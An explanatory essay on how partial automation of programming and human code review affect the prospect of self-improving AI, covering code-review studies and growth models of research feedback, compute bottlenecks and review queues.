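# Partial automation of programming, human code review and the prospect of self-improving AI

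## Programming tasks, code review and the idea of self-improving AI

Partial automation of programming means that tools do some of the work of making software and people do the rest. For decades, programs have translated, tested and checked code by following fixed rules. In the 2020s, large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text and code, began to do work that fixed rules could not cover, including writing new code. Some now run as coding agents, which edit files, run the code and revise the result with little human input.

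Staff at the companies that build these models use them to write code for the next models, so better AI can speed up the development of better AI. Writers have discussed such a loop since the 1960s, mostly assuming that a machine would do the whole job. It is less clear what to expect when the machine does part of the job and a person still reviews the code before anyone uses it.

### From request to release

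Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, and a customer who spent exactly 50 euros complains about being charged for delivery. The fix is tiny, but it goes through much the same steps as any other change to a large program.

Someone first has to specify what the program should do. The complaint does not make clear whether the 50 euros is counted before or after a discount, and a developer who guesses wrong will implement the wrong rule, even if the code has no errors. The developer then finds the line that compares the total with 50 and changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to". A compiler translates the edited text into instructions that a machine can run. It rejects text that breaks the rules of the programming language, but it cannot detect that the shop meant to include totals of exactly 50 euros.

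To test the repair, the developer runs the program on orders of 49.99, 50 and 50.01 euros and compares the results with the right answers. The developer also reruns older tests, in case the repair has broken something elsewhere. Before language models, people wrote the tests and a program called a test runner executed them. A linter then checks the code against fixed rules about style and common errors without running it, and might flag an unused variable.

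The developer now submits the edits as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a colleague reviews and then approves, comments on or rejects. After approval, someone merges the change into the codebase that all the developers share and then deploys it, using scripts that copy the new version to the machines that serve customers, often a few at a time to limit the damage from any fault. Refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does, goes through the same steps.

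Fixed rules had already automated much of this work before language models arrived. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google ran style checks and tests before a change could enter the codebase, and developers had to override any failure explicitly. Another 110 analysis programs, covering more than 30 languages, posted comments alongside the human reviewer's. Reviewers could mark these comments as not useful, and Google fixed or switched off programs that received too many such marks. People were mostly left to decide what to build, write it, and judge whether a change was good.

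### What reviewers do

Code review began as a meeting. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the procedure used at IBM. The code first had to compile cleanly, so that nobody spent time on errors a machine could find. Then about four people met: a moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester. One of them explained the logic branch by branch while the group looked for errors. They did not look for solutions, because Fagan thought a team worked best with one aim at a time. The programmer fixed the errors afterwards, and the moderator checked that none remained unfixed. One full round took 90 to 100 person-hours for operating system code.

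Fagan thought inspections were worthwhile because errors are 10 to 100 times more expensive to repair late in a project than early. In one project, inspections of design and code found about two thirds of all the errors detected during development, before any machine testing. In a smaller program at the insurer Aetna, the share was 82%. Coding productivity in his main study rose by 23%, even counting the inspection time. But a further inspection, held after the programmers had tested their own components, took 20 hours more per thousand lines of code than it saved, so the gain depended on when the inspection took place. Fagan was measuring his own method on a handful of projects, and he warned that the figures could not be generalized to every situation.

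By the 2010s most firms had dropped the meeting. Reviewers now opened the change in a special tool when it suited them and typed comments beside the lines. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), studied what this lighter kind of review achieved at Microsoft. They watched 17 developers at work, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by content. Finding defects was the top motive for 44% of the programmers, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as clearer code or the removal of unused lines. Most of the defects were small slips in logic, like the one that overcharged the customer with the 50-euro order, and five comments concerned security.

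Counting comments somewhat understates the value of review, because one security hole matters more than fifty remarks on naming, and no count includes the mistakes that programmers avoid because they know a colleague will look. But the interviews supported the count, with some developers complaining that reviewers remark on formatting because it is easy. The hard part of review is understanding the change. The programmers rated finding defects as the purpose that requires the most understanding, and 91% said that unfamiliar files took longer to review. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that teams should be wary of relying on review for quality assurance.

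Sadowski and colleagues learned in an interview that an early Google employee introduced code review mainly to make developers write code that other developers could understand, rather than to find defects. Review also meant that more than one person knew each part of the codebase, so the knowledge remained when someone left. *Critique*, a chapter by Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs on Google's review tool, also gives readability and ease of maintenance as the main goal, but it has the same lead author and so adds little independent confirmation.

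Code review at Google had become light, according to records of 9 million changes from 2014 to 2016. The median change altered 24 lines, had one reviewer and completed the process in under four hours. Developers spent about three hours a week reviewing. When researchers asked 44 engineers about a change they had recently submitted, only two said that the comments had found a bug, but all 44 called review at Google valuable. Part of that value came from learning. New staff received more than twice as many comments per change as experienced colleagues, and developers came to know far more files through reviewing than they edited.

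Review also makes someone answerable for a change, a benefit that is harder to measure. The firm can ask a particular person why the change went in. At Google, a change needs the approval of a person who owns the code in question, and managers at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird that nobody should be able to make changes "secretly". Being answerable need not involve punishment, and Fagan insisted that managers keep inspection results out of performance appraisals. A program can read a change and flag defects, perhaps more reliably than a tired colleague, but a firm cannot hold the program to account for letting the change through. Anyone who proposes to replace human review with such a program has to say what will happen to accountability and the spread of knowledge, as well as how many bugs the program catches.

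### Where programming sits in building an AI model

The developers of an AI model write programs that prepare the training data, run the training across thousands of chips and measure the result. They have to specify, write, test and review changes to these programs, much as they would with other software. But a change can be correct and pass every test without improving the model, so they also need to run an experiment to find out whether it helps.

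Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if its training data came in a different order. The team writes code to reorder the data and trains two small models, one with the change and one without. Someone must then decide whether the difference between them is real and whether it would hold in a model a hundred times larger. Writing the code is engineering, while choosing this experiment over fifty others and interpreting its result is research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between "taste" (having good ideas) and execution. Coding agents most obviously help with execution, but that help does little for a team that keeps choosing poor experiments.

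The two small models also need computing power, or compute, which faster programming does not supply. Cunningham and colleagues treat compute as an input separate from human labour and divide it among experiments, the final training of a model, and the running of AI systems that assist the researchers. They cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. If programmers begin to produce experiments twice as fast, there may not be enough chips to run them any sooner.

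All this effort largely improves algorithmic efficiency, meaning that it reduces the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that came from engineering and how much from research. The economists ask AI companies for staff figures that separate researchers from engineers, because the available headcounts combine them.

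The distinction between research and engineering may also matter for code review. Google's early employee said that review marked the point at which a research codebase, built for quick prototypes, became a production codebase that future engineers would have to read. An AI company has both kinds of code. A script for one small experiment may need only a quick look from a colleague, but shared training code needs closer review because an error there can spoil a very expensive run.

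### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

The idea that machines might improve machines predates these tools. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine, one far cleverer than any person, could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s and may well have coined it. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) traces how the idea changed later. In 2007 Yudkowsky wrote of a "seed AI", a program built to understand and modify itself, and expected true recursive self-improvement only once the program had considerable general intelligence. By 2013 he was asking how much extra ability a system gains when it uses its ability to improve itself.

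Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, but he left out a premise. The philosopher David Chalmers spelled it out in 2010: a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. That premise could be false. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if another input such as compute runs short, a machine may design a better machine without setting off an explosion.

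Good started from a machine that already surpassed everyone, whereas present-day writers start from tools that do part of the work and use the old phrase for several different situations. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found the same terms used for very different ambitions, from a model that revises its own answer to a system that conducts AI research. In a note from METR, which assesses the abilities and risks of advanced AI systems, two of its researchers identify three meanings in public debate.

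The loosest definition of self-improving AI counts any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk are among those who use the term this way. By that standard, self-improvement is not new, and Cunningham and colleagues observe that most technologies would arguably qualify. Engineers, for example, have long used computers to design computer chips.

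A more demanding meaning requires the feedback to be strong enough to make progress accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues define the strong form, self-sustaining acceleration, as progress that keeps speeding up even if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stop growing. This condition matters because the leading AI companies have been doubling or tripling their staff each year and the stock of AI chips has more than tripled annually, so some acceleration would be unsurprising even if the models contributed nothing. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, sets a stricter requirement, that each system help produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work. Progress can speed up over calendar time without meeting this requirement, because more machines are doing more work in parallel.

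The last meaning is full autonomy, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, use the term in this sense. Full autonomy and acceleration can each occur without the other, so a firm need not pass through one to reach the other. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes a milestone at which machines can only just keep a field going without people, "painstakingly limping along". A company at that point would have autonomy but very likely slower progress. Progress could also accelerate while a person still approved every pull request. A company might keep its reviewers, by choice or because the law required it, long after machines could do the work without them.

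Anthropic meets the loosest meaning of self-improving AI, feedback, because Claude helps to write the code behind the next Claude, but it meets neither of the others. Favaro and Clark reported that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score for a model's ability. On the rough calculation of Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration would sustain itself only if a one-point rise in that index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The speed-ups that engineers report suggest about 9%. This estimate is shaky and covers AI development in general, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising, but on present evidence the feedback is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. Favaro and Clark wrote in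 June 2026 that "we are not there yet" on autonomy.

The remaining questions are how strong the feedback is when AI does only part of the work and how human review affects it. Human reviewers need hours that a coding agent does not, so review could limit the whole loop to the speed at which people read. Review may also catch errors early, when they cost far less to fix, if Fagan's figures are any guide.

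## Growth models: how strong the feedback must be

The comparison between a required 15% and an observed 9% comes from a growth model, and the result depends heavily on the model's inputs. Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles I. Jones published in 1995. In that model, the flow of new ideas depends on how much research people do and how many ideas they already have. More research yields more ideas, but each idea usually makes the next one harder to find, because people find the easy ones first.

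When economists apply the model to AI, they use algorithmic efficiency to represent the ideas found so far. Suppose a team of 100 researchers doubles efficiency in one year. In the simplest version of the model, the same 100 people need two years for the next doubling and four years for the one after that. Efficiency would keep doubling every year only if the team also doubled every year.

With A for algorithmic efficiency and R for research effort, and leaving out a constant, the model is:

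growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero and R stays the same, growth slows as A rises. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and it falls below one if people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, the number of doublings of efficiency that each doubling of effort can support. It equals 1 in the example of the 100 researchers. Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors have found β well above zero, so steady progress there has required more and more research.

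### Adding AI to the research team

Now let AI do some of the research. Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Ideas become harder to find, which takes β per cent off the growth rate. But the same training compute now produces a more capable model, and that model adds to research effort. The extra effort raises the growth rate by λ times the percentage increase in effort. Progress speeds up if this gain is larger than the loss. Dividing both by β gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

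return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Both responses are elasticities, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. If the product of the two is exactly one, efficiency grows exponentially at a steady rate. If it is below one, growth slows unless the company keeps adding people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues have usable figures for two of the three terms. To calculate the return to research, they use a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Staff and chips at the leading companies have also grown roughly threefold a year, so efficiency and effort have doubled at the same pace, which gives a return of 1.

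The estimate of how much efficiency raises capability comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across models, the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. The economists assume that doubling efficiency does as much for a model as doubling its training compute, so it also adds 4.5 points. With a return of 1, acceleration sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which requires about 15% more effort per point (1 ÷ 6.5 = 0.154). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

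Nobody has measured how much research effort responds to capability, the remaining term, so this rough estimate relies on engineers' reports. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code, and studies then did not clearly show any uplift. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, engineers put their uplift at about fourfold. If uplift started from none, it doubled twice in 16 points, or once every 8 points, while the condition requires a doubling every 4.5 points. The estimated response is ln(4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point.

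The product of the three terms is then 1 × 6.5 × 0.087, or about 0.56. If outside inputs kept growing steadily and the elasticities stayed constant, the model implies that efficiency would eventually grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would without the feedback loop (1 ÷ (1 − 0.56)). Partial automation could therefore more than double the pace of progress, but progress would still depend on hiring and new chips.

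*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a closely related threshold and finds that feedback just above it may be hard to distinguish from ordinary growth.

### How easily the verdict changes

In a METR note, two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. Changing one input at a time shows how loose it is. The percentages in the first row below come from the paper, and the rest are calculated. The last row is hypothetical, while the others use only figures listed in the paper.

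| Assumption | Return to research | Required rise in research effort per ECI point | Estimated rise per point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original calibration | 1.0 | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Uplift is twofold | 1.0 | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 2.1 | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year and uplift is twofold | 2.1 | 7% | 4% | 0.59 |
| Labour is one third of research inputs | 1.0 | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |
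| All the uplift came in the last 8 points | 1.0 | 15% | 17% | 1.13 |

Twofold uplift is the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, and at that level the loop is half as strong as estimated. The 2026 estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year reverses the conclusion. If that estimate is right and research effort triples each year, the return is ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1. Research effort then has to double only every 9.4 points, and on the engineers' figures it doubles every 8, which is fast enough.

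That reversal may be wrong because it combines estimates that differ in date and scope. The tenfold estimate of efficiency growth is recent and covers all of model development, while the threefold estimate of effort growth is older and covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so total research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If it grows more than about 3.7-fold a year, the product falls below one again even with tenfold growth in efficiency.

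The last row matters because the 9% is an average over more than a year, so it would not show a recent rise. If the entire fourfold uplift came within the last 8 points, the current response would be about 17% per point, which would be enough to pass.

Narrowly passing the threshold would not cause an immediate explosion. In Burtsev's model, an improvement must go through a full development cycle before it can speed up the next round of research, which limits how fast gains can compound. If the product were 1.18 and a cycle took six months, a small extra gain in capability would take at least two years to double, however much research the company did in the meantime. This figure is again calculated from his formula for the maximum rate.

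### Why uplift overstates research effort

The fourfold figure is engineers' own estimate of how much more they get done with AI. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Even an accurate figure would overstate the increase in research effort, because labour is only one input to research.

We can infer how much each input counts from what companies spend on it. A company that keeps its costs down will move money between people and chips until an extra dollar on either brings the same benefit. An input that takes a third of the budget then has an elasticity of about one third, so a 1% increase in that input raises research effort by about a third of 1%. By one estimate, researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of training models. If labour has the same share of research, quadrupling it multiplies total effort by only about 1.6, which is 3% per ECI point.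 At 3% per point, the loop fails the test even with tenfold growth in efficiency, which gives a product of 0.39.

The response can also be estimated without a survey. Cunningham and colleagues describe an AI workforce as a number of copies, each of a certain quality. Older estimates imply that one ECI point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more copies. The effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running the copies. For the effect to reach 15% per point, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers if the higher estimate is right, and slightly more than the entire budget if the lower one is. The economists found no data on what companies spend, but OpenAI's 100-fold increase implies that the share of its research compute going to coding agents was at most 1% six months earlier,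 since no share can exceed 100%.

These corrections mostly lower the estimate, so the judgement that the loop was not yet self-sustaining over this period looks more secure than the 9% figure. The loop's current strength is less certain, because spending on AI researchers has grown quickly and efficiency growth is poorly known.

### Compute, data and labour as bottlenecks

So far the elasticities have stayed constant, but they may fall if AI takes over more of the research while the number of chips stays the same. How far they fall depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If it is above one, clever planning can make up for missing chips, but if it is below one, the scarcer input eventually limits overall research progress.

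Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume an AI that can fully replace human researchers and a fixed number of chips. If the elasticity of substitution is above one, explosive growth requires only that the return to research exceed one. If the elasticity is below one, ideas would have to get easier to find as they accumulate. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a human team of constant size could then set off an explosion without AI.

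The elasticity estimate uses staff numbers, wages, chip prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The dataset has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies moved strongly towards compute. On this evidence the elasticity is 2.58, which means that people and chips replace each other easily.

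But researchers may need experiments close in size to the latest models, and those became more expensive as the models grew. When Whitfill and Wu count such experiments instead of raw compute, they estimate an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

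Nearly the same data therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data are limited. Whitfill and Wu had no data series for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company and in every year. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and they warn that the second could be badly wrong. The choice between the two estimates depends on how reliably small experiments predict results in large models, which cannot be determined from 27 observations.

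The size of experiments matters for algorithmic progress itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements may therefore pay off only when a company also trains with more compute. If so, doubling efficiency is not equivalent to doubling compute, and the response of 6.5 is probably too high when the number of chips is fixed. However, researchers may have found methods suited to ever larger models because they were building ever larger models. A company short of chips would have good reason to look for methods that work at small scale.

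The evidence on training data is also mixed. According to one view the economists cite, most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of web text. A company can gain from filtering only once. But companies also build practice tasks for the later stages of training, and AI could help produce many more of them. According to another view, most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less serious.

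Benjamin Jones (2025), a different economist from the Jones of the 1995 model, finds that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how well it performs them, and how strongly the tasks left to people limit overall progress. In AI development, one of those tasks may be choosing which experiments to run.

### Spurts when AI improves only some of the parts

AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check. A program can quickly measure whether new code makes a model run faster, but testing a new model architecture may require an expensive training run. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce growth spurts, periods in which progress accelerates and then stalls.

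If a training process has two steps that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second, then halving the second step's compute cuts the total from 100 units to 75. Two more halvings bring the total to 62.5 and then about 56, but it can never fall below the 50 units that the first step uses. Each doubling of the second step's efficiency therefore does less for the whole process, which someone measuring only that step would miss. A spurt of progress can also end because a step has a natural limit. For example, code that already uses chips at 50% of their capacity can get at most twice as fast.

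A whole line of research can run out in much the same way. In Burtsev's model, the feedback can be strong enough to amplify itself for a while, then drop below the threshold as the remaining improvements become harder to find. Feedback that is above the threshold one year may therefore be below it the next, although a new scientific approach might restart the self-amplification.

The spurt might also stay inside AI research. Models could become very good at making other models cheaper to train without becoming much better at the work that most businesses pay for. The feedback loop would then be real, and gains in algorithmic efficiency would accelerate, but with little effect on the rest of the economy.

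The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects something like this in *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects. He accepts that AI is automating engineering and that agents will soon run basic experiments, but he expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. One reason is that agents do well when they have a single number to improve, such as a model's error on a test text, but lowering it does not always make the model more useful to users. He argues that the best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once.

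Lambert's second reason is that a researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks for agents every day. The agents also resemble one another, so adding more brings more repetition. Lastly, people in an organization still compete for chips and decide who gets them, although he considers this a smaller obstacle.

Lambert doesn't estimate how large these losses are, and he assumes that human intuition and supervision will remain necessary. He also quotes an argument by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, that science becomes harder as it advances. That argument alone doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration, because the Jones model already assumes diminishing returns and still allows such acceleration if the feedback outweighs them. Lambert's point about parallel agents is more useful because it gives a reason why the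 response of research effort might weaken just as companies start to run thousands of agents.

### If AI did all the research

More optimistic estimates of the loop's strength often assume more than partial automation. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen once AI automates AI research. Forethought, the research organization that published the report, describes systems that handle everything from choosing research questions to testing the finished model.

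This assumption makes the condition much easier to meet. Under partial automation, a 1% gain in efficiency currently leads to about 0.56% more research effort, by the engineers' reports. If AI did all the work, a 1% gain in the efficiency of running models would let the same chips run 1% more AI researchers, even if each one was no cleverer than before. If experiments did not hold it back, research effort would then rise at least as fast as efficiency, and acceleration would need only a return to research above one. Eth and Davidson's estimates of that return range from 1 to 4.

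Eth and Davidson also consider the objections that training a model from scratch takes months and that experiments need a lot of compute. They think companies could work around both, because algorithmic improvements have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, and each round of progress could reduce the compute needed for the next round of experiments. This works less well if researchers always need experiments near the size of the latest model, since companies may use the compute that better algorithms save to train a larger model, which then needs larger experiments.

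Other feedback loops run through the wider economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that make one another more productive, with higher output paying for more research. In their simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough through the remaining tasks.

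Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software feedback alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%. It gives about 65% for feedback through better chip technology and about 80% for feedback through producing more chips. These estimates are judgements based on qualitative arguments, and they apply only after AI has automated its own research.

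Economic feedback could add to the 0.56 that the engineers' reports imply for software today. But its strength depends on how much AI raises output, and the wider economy shows little sign of that so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This feedback is easier to see inside the AI companies, whose revenue has roughly tripled each year and helps pay for chips, although most of their money still comes from investors.

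### If people keep a shrinking share

A newer model, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), covers the stages between today's tools and full automation. Tadepalli objects to models that treat research effort as one quantity, because they imply that enough first-year students could outperform the best researcher in the field. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work that a given stock of chips can do on those tasks.

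In his model AI never takes over every task. Acceleration can still sustain itself, but only if the share of tasks left to people shrinks fast enough and the chips do more and more work on the tasks AI has taken over. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit the pace, and if only capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast the human share shrinks. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes successfully half the time, and it has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Combining this with data on how long different tasks take, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. His index of capability is 3.45, well above the required threshold of 1, though the plausible range runs from 0.60 to 8.22.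 His index of efficiency is 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

When Tadepalli draws the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49% of draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, and he leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments. The result does not contradict the product of 0.56, because he asks whether acceleration would eventually sustain itself if recent trends in automation continued, while Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop has been since coding agents appeared.

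The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is a weak point in both calibrations. Among Tadepalli's draws, both conditions hold in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all his other inputs together.

His method also assumes that AI takes over every task shorter than its time horizon. Approving a pull request usually takes a person much less than a day, so the calculation would count it as work that AI can already do, even at a company that requires a human to do it.

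## Models of human review: how much one slow step limits the whole

If a company requires a person to approve every pull request, review stays at human speed however fast the other steps become. How much this slows the company down depends on how much of the work people still do and on whether anything else can do that work instead.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up a program less than one might hope, because part of the program has to run one step after another. The same arithmetic works for any job done in sequence. If steps that take a share p of the time become s times faster, then for the whole job:

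speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a change to a program takes ten hours, six for writing and testing the code and four for specifying, reviewing and releasing it. If coding agents do the writing and testing ten times faster, in 36 minutes, the change takes 4.6 hours, so the whole job is 2.2 times faster. Even if the agents worked instantly, the other four hours would remain, so the whole job could be at most 2.5 times faster.

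Making the agents a hundred times faster instead of ten would raise the speed-up only from 2.2 to about 2.5. Keeping them at ten times and cutting the human part from four hours to two would raise it to 3.8. Once coding is fast, a company gains far more by reducing the human hours than by buying faster agents. The maximum speed-up also depends on how much of the human part is review, and it could be much higher if review is a small share. If review took one of the original ten hours and agents did everything else instantly, the job could become ten times faster.

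### People and machines as separate inputs

Amdahl's law fits a developer who does every step in turn, because an hour saved on coding goes straight to the remaining work. At a company where agents write the code and a fixed group of people specifies and reviews it, faster coding gives those people no extra hours. Economists describe such a company with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let A be AI effort and H human effort, both starting at 1. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.25, the function is:

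output = (½ × A^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates the elasticity for software development at 0.25, which gives the exponent 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. The equal weights are only illustrative.

If the company then uses ten times as much AI effort with the same people, the AI term nearly vanishes, the bracket falls from 1 to 0.5005, and output rises by 26%. Even unlimited AI effort would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to that gain. The first doubling of AI effort alone raises output by 21%. After the tenfold increase, doubling the number of people would nearly double output.

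The ceiling depends heavily on the assumed weights and elasticity. If people had a weight of one tenth instead of one half, unlimited AI effort would raise output by 115%, and if they had a weight of nine tenths, by only 4%. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) cites an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields whose median estimate corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.5. With that elasticity and equal weights, multiplying AI effort by ten raises output by 82%, and unlimited AI effort doubles it. That earlier study compared teams with different people, so its estimate may not apply to machines.

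### Weak links in research

An elasticity below one makes this a weak-link model, named after the chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) illustrates this with desktop computers. People now have 100 million times more transistors each than in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. A person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can then invert it almost instantly.

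Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied the model to research, dividing it into many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. If machines take over a batch of tasks and automation then stops, researchers concentrate on the remaining tasks and research output jumps. By their formula, halving the number of human tasks multiplies research output by about 2.5 if the elasticity is 0.25 and machines are plentiful. The jump happens only once, and if ideas get harder to find, long-run growth returns to its old rate.

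Growth stays higher if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Even a fixed number of researchers can then sustain growth, because they spread their time over fewer and fewer tasks. If the elasticity is below one, growth without limit requires machines to do every task.

A permanent rule that people must read every change would keep this process from reaching full automation. Machines could take over task after task, but human review would remain and eventually limit the rest.

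Benjamin Jones compares the effects of better machines and wider automation. He assumes an elasticity of 0.5 and that a third of the research budget goes to machines. If the machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, research would speed up 2.25-fold. If they also took over a quarter of the human tasks, it would speed up fourfold, and if they took over nine tenths, 225-fold. Even infinitely productive machines would have to take over roughly half of the human tasks to speed up research tenfold. These are the initial gains for a given budget, and they would shrink later if ideas became harder to find.

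Weak links can delay an acceleration without preventing it. Charles Jones thinks that faster economic growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of weak links, and that this will postpone the large gains. He and Christopher Tonetti simulated the US economy in a companion paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). According to a summary by Markus' Academy, a webinar series at Princeton, they found that AI may deliver explosive growth, but with a 75-year delay. The simulation covers the whole economy, so we can infer little from the figure about the delay inside a software company.

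### A queue of pull requests

Neither Amdahl's law nor the production function includes the time a change spends waiting for a reviewer. The simplest queueing model has one line of changes that arrive at random, and reading times that also vary at random. If reviewers can clear μ changes a day and λ arrive, the average change spends this many days in review:

time in review = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

If a team of reviewers can clear 10 changes a day and 8 arrive each day, the average change spends half a day in review. If 9.5 arrive, it spends two days, so raising submissions by less than a fifth makes review take four times as long. The average number of changes waiting or under review grows from 4 to 19. If 12 arrive each day, the backlog keeps growing by two a day.

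Below that limit, review delays changes but does not cap output. Ten improvements that each build on the one before take 5 days to get through review when 8 changes arrive a day, and 20 days when 9.5 arrive. A 20-day wait would annoy the developers, but it is short compared with the months it can take to develop a new AI model. Above the limit, the reviewers' capacity determines how many changes go in, and faster coding only adds to the backlog.

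The programmer Armin Ronacher describes such a backlog in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026) at OpenClaw, an open-source AI project that had more than 2,500 open pull requests in February 2026. In projects like this, many requests become impossible to merge because the rest of the code changes while they wait, so a long queue wastes work as well as delaying it. Ronacher argues that a project in this position can only restrict what comes in. Pi, another open-source project, automatically closes pull requests from anyone its maintainers do not already trust.

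The queue model counts changes but doesn't measure their value. Reviewers who can read only 10 changes a day still benefit if more capable agents submit 10 better ones. Better changes avoid the review limit only if they are no harder to understand, and developers already find understanding changes the hardest part of review.

### What a fixed human input does to the feedback loop

Whether acceleration sustains itself depends on how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable. In the production function above, a 1% increase in AI effort at first raises output by 0.5%. After AI effort has doubled, another 1% raises output by only 0.11%, and after it has grown tenfold, by 0.001%. If human input never grows, the effect of AI capability on research effort falls towards zero, and so does the feedback.

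Suppose one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth 30% more AI workers, the higher of the older estimates. With equal weights, each point would at first raise research effort by the required 15%. Once AI effort had doubled, another point would raise research effort by about 3%, and once AI effort had grown tenfold, by 0.03%. Research effort would then be almost constant, and progress would slow as it did for the fixed team of 100 researchers.

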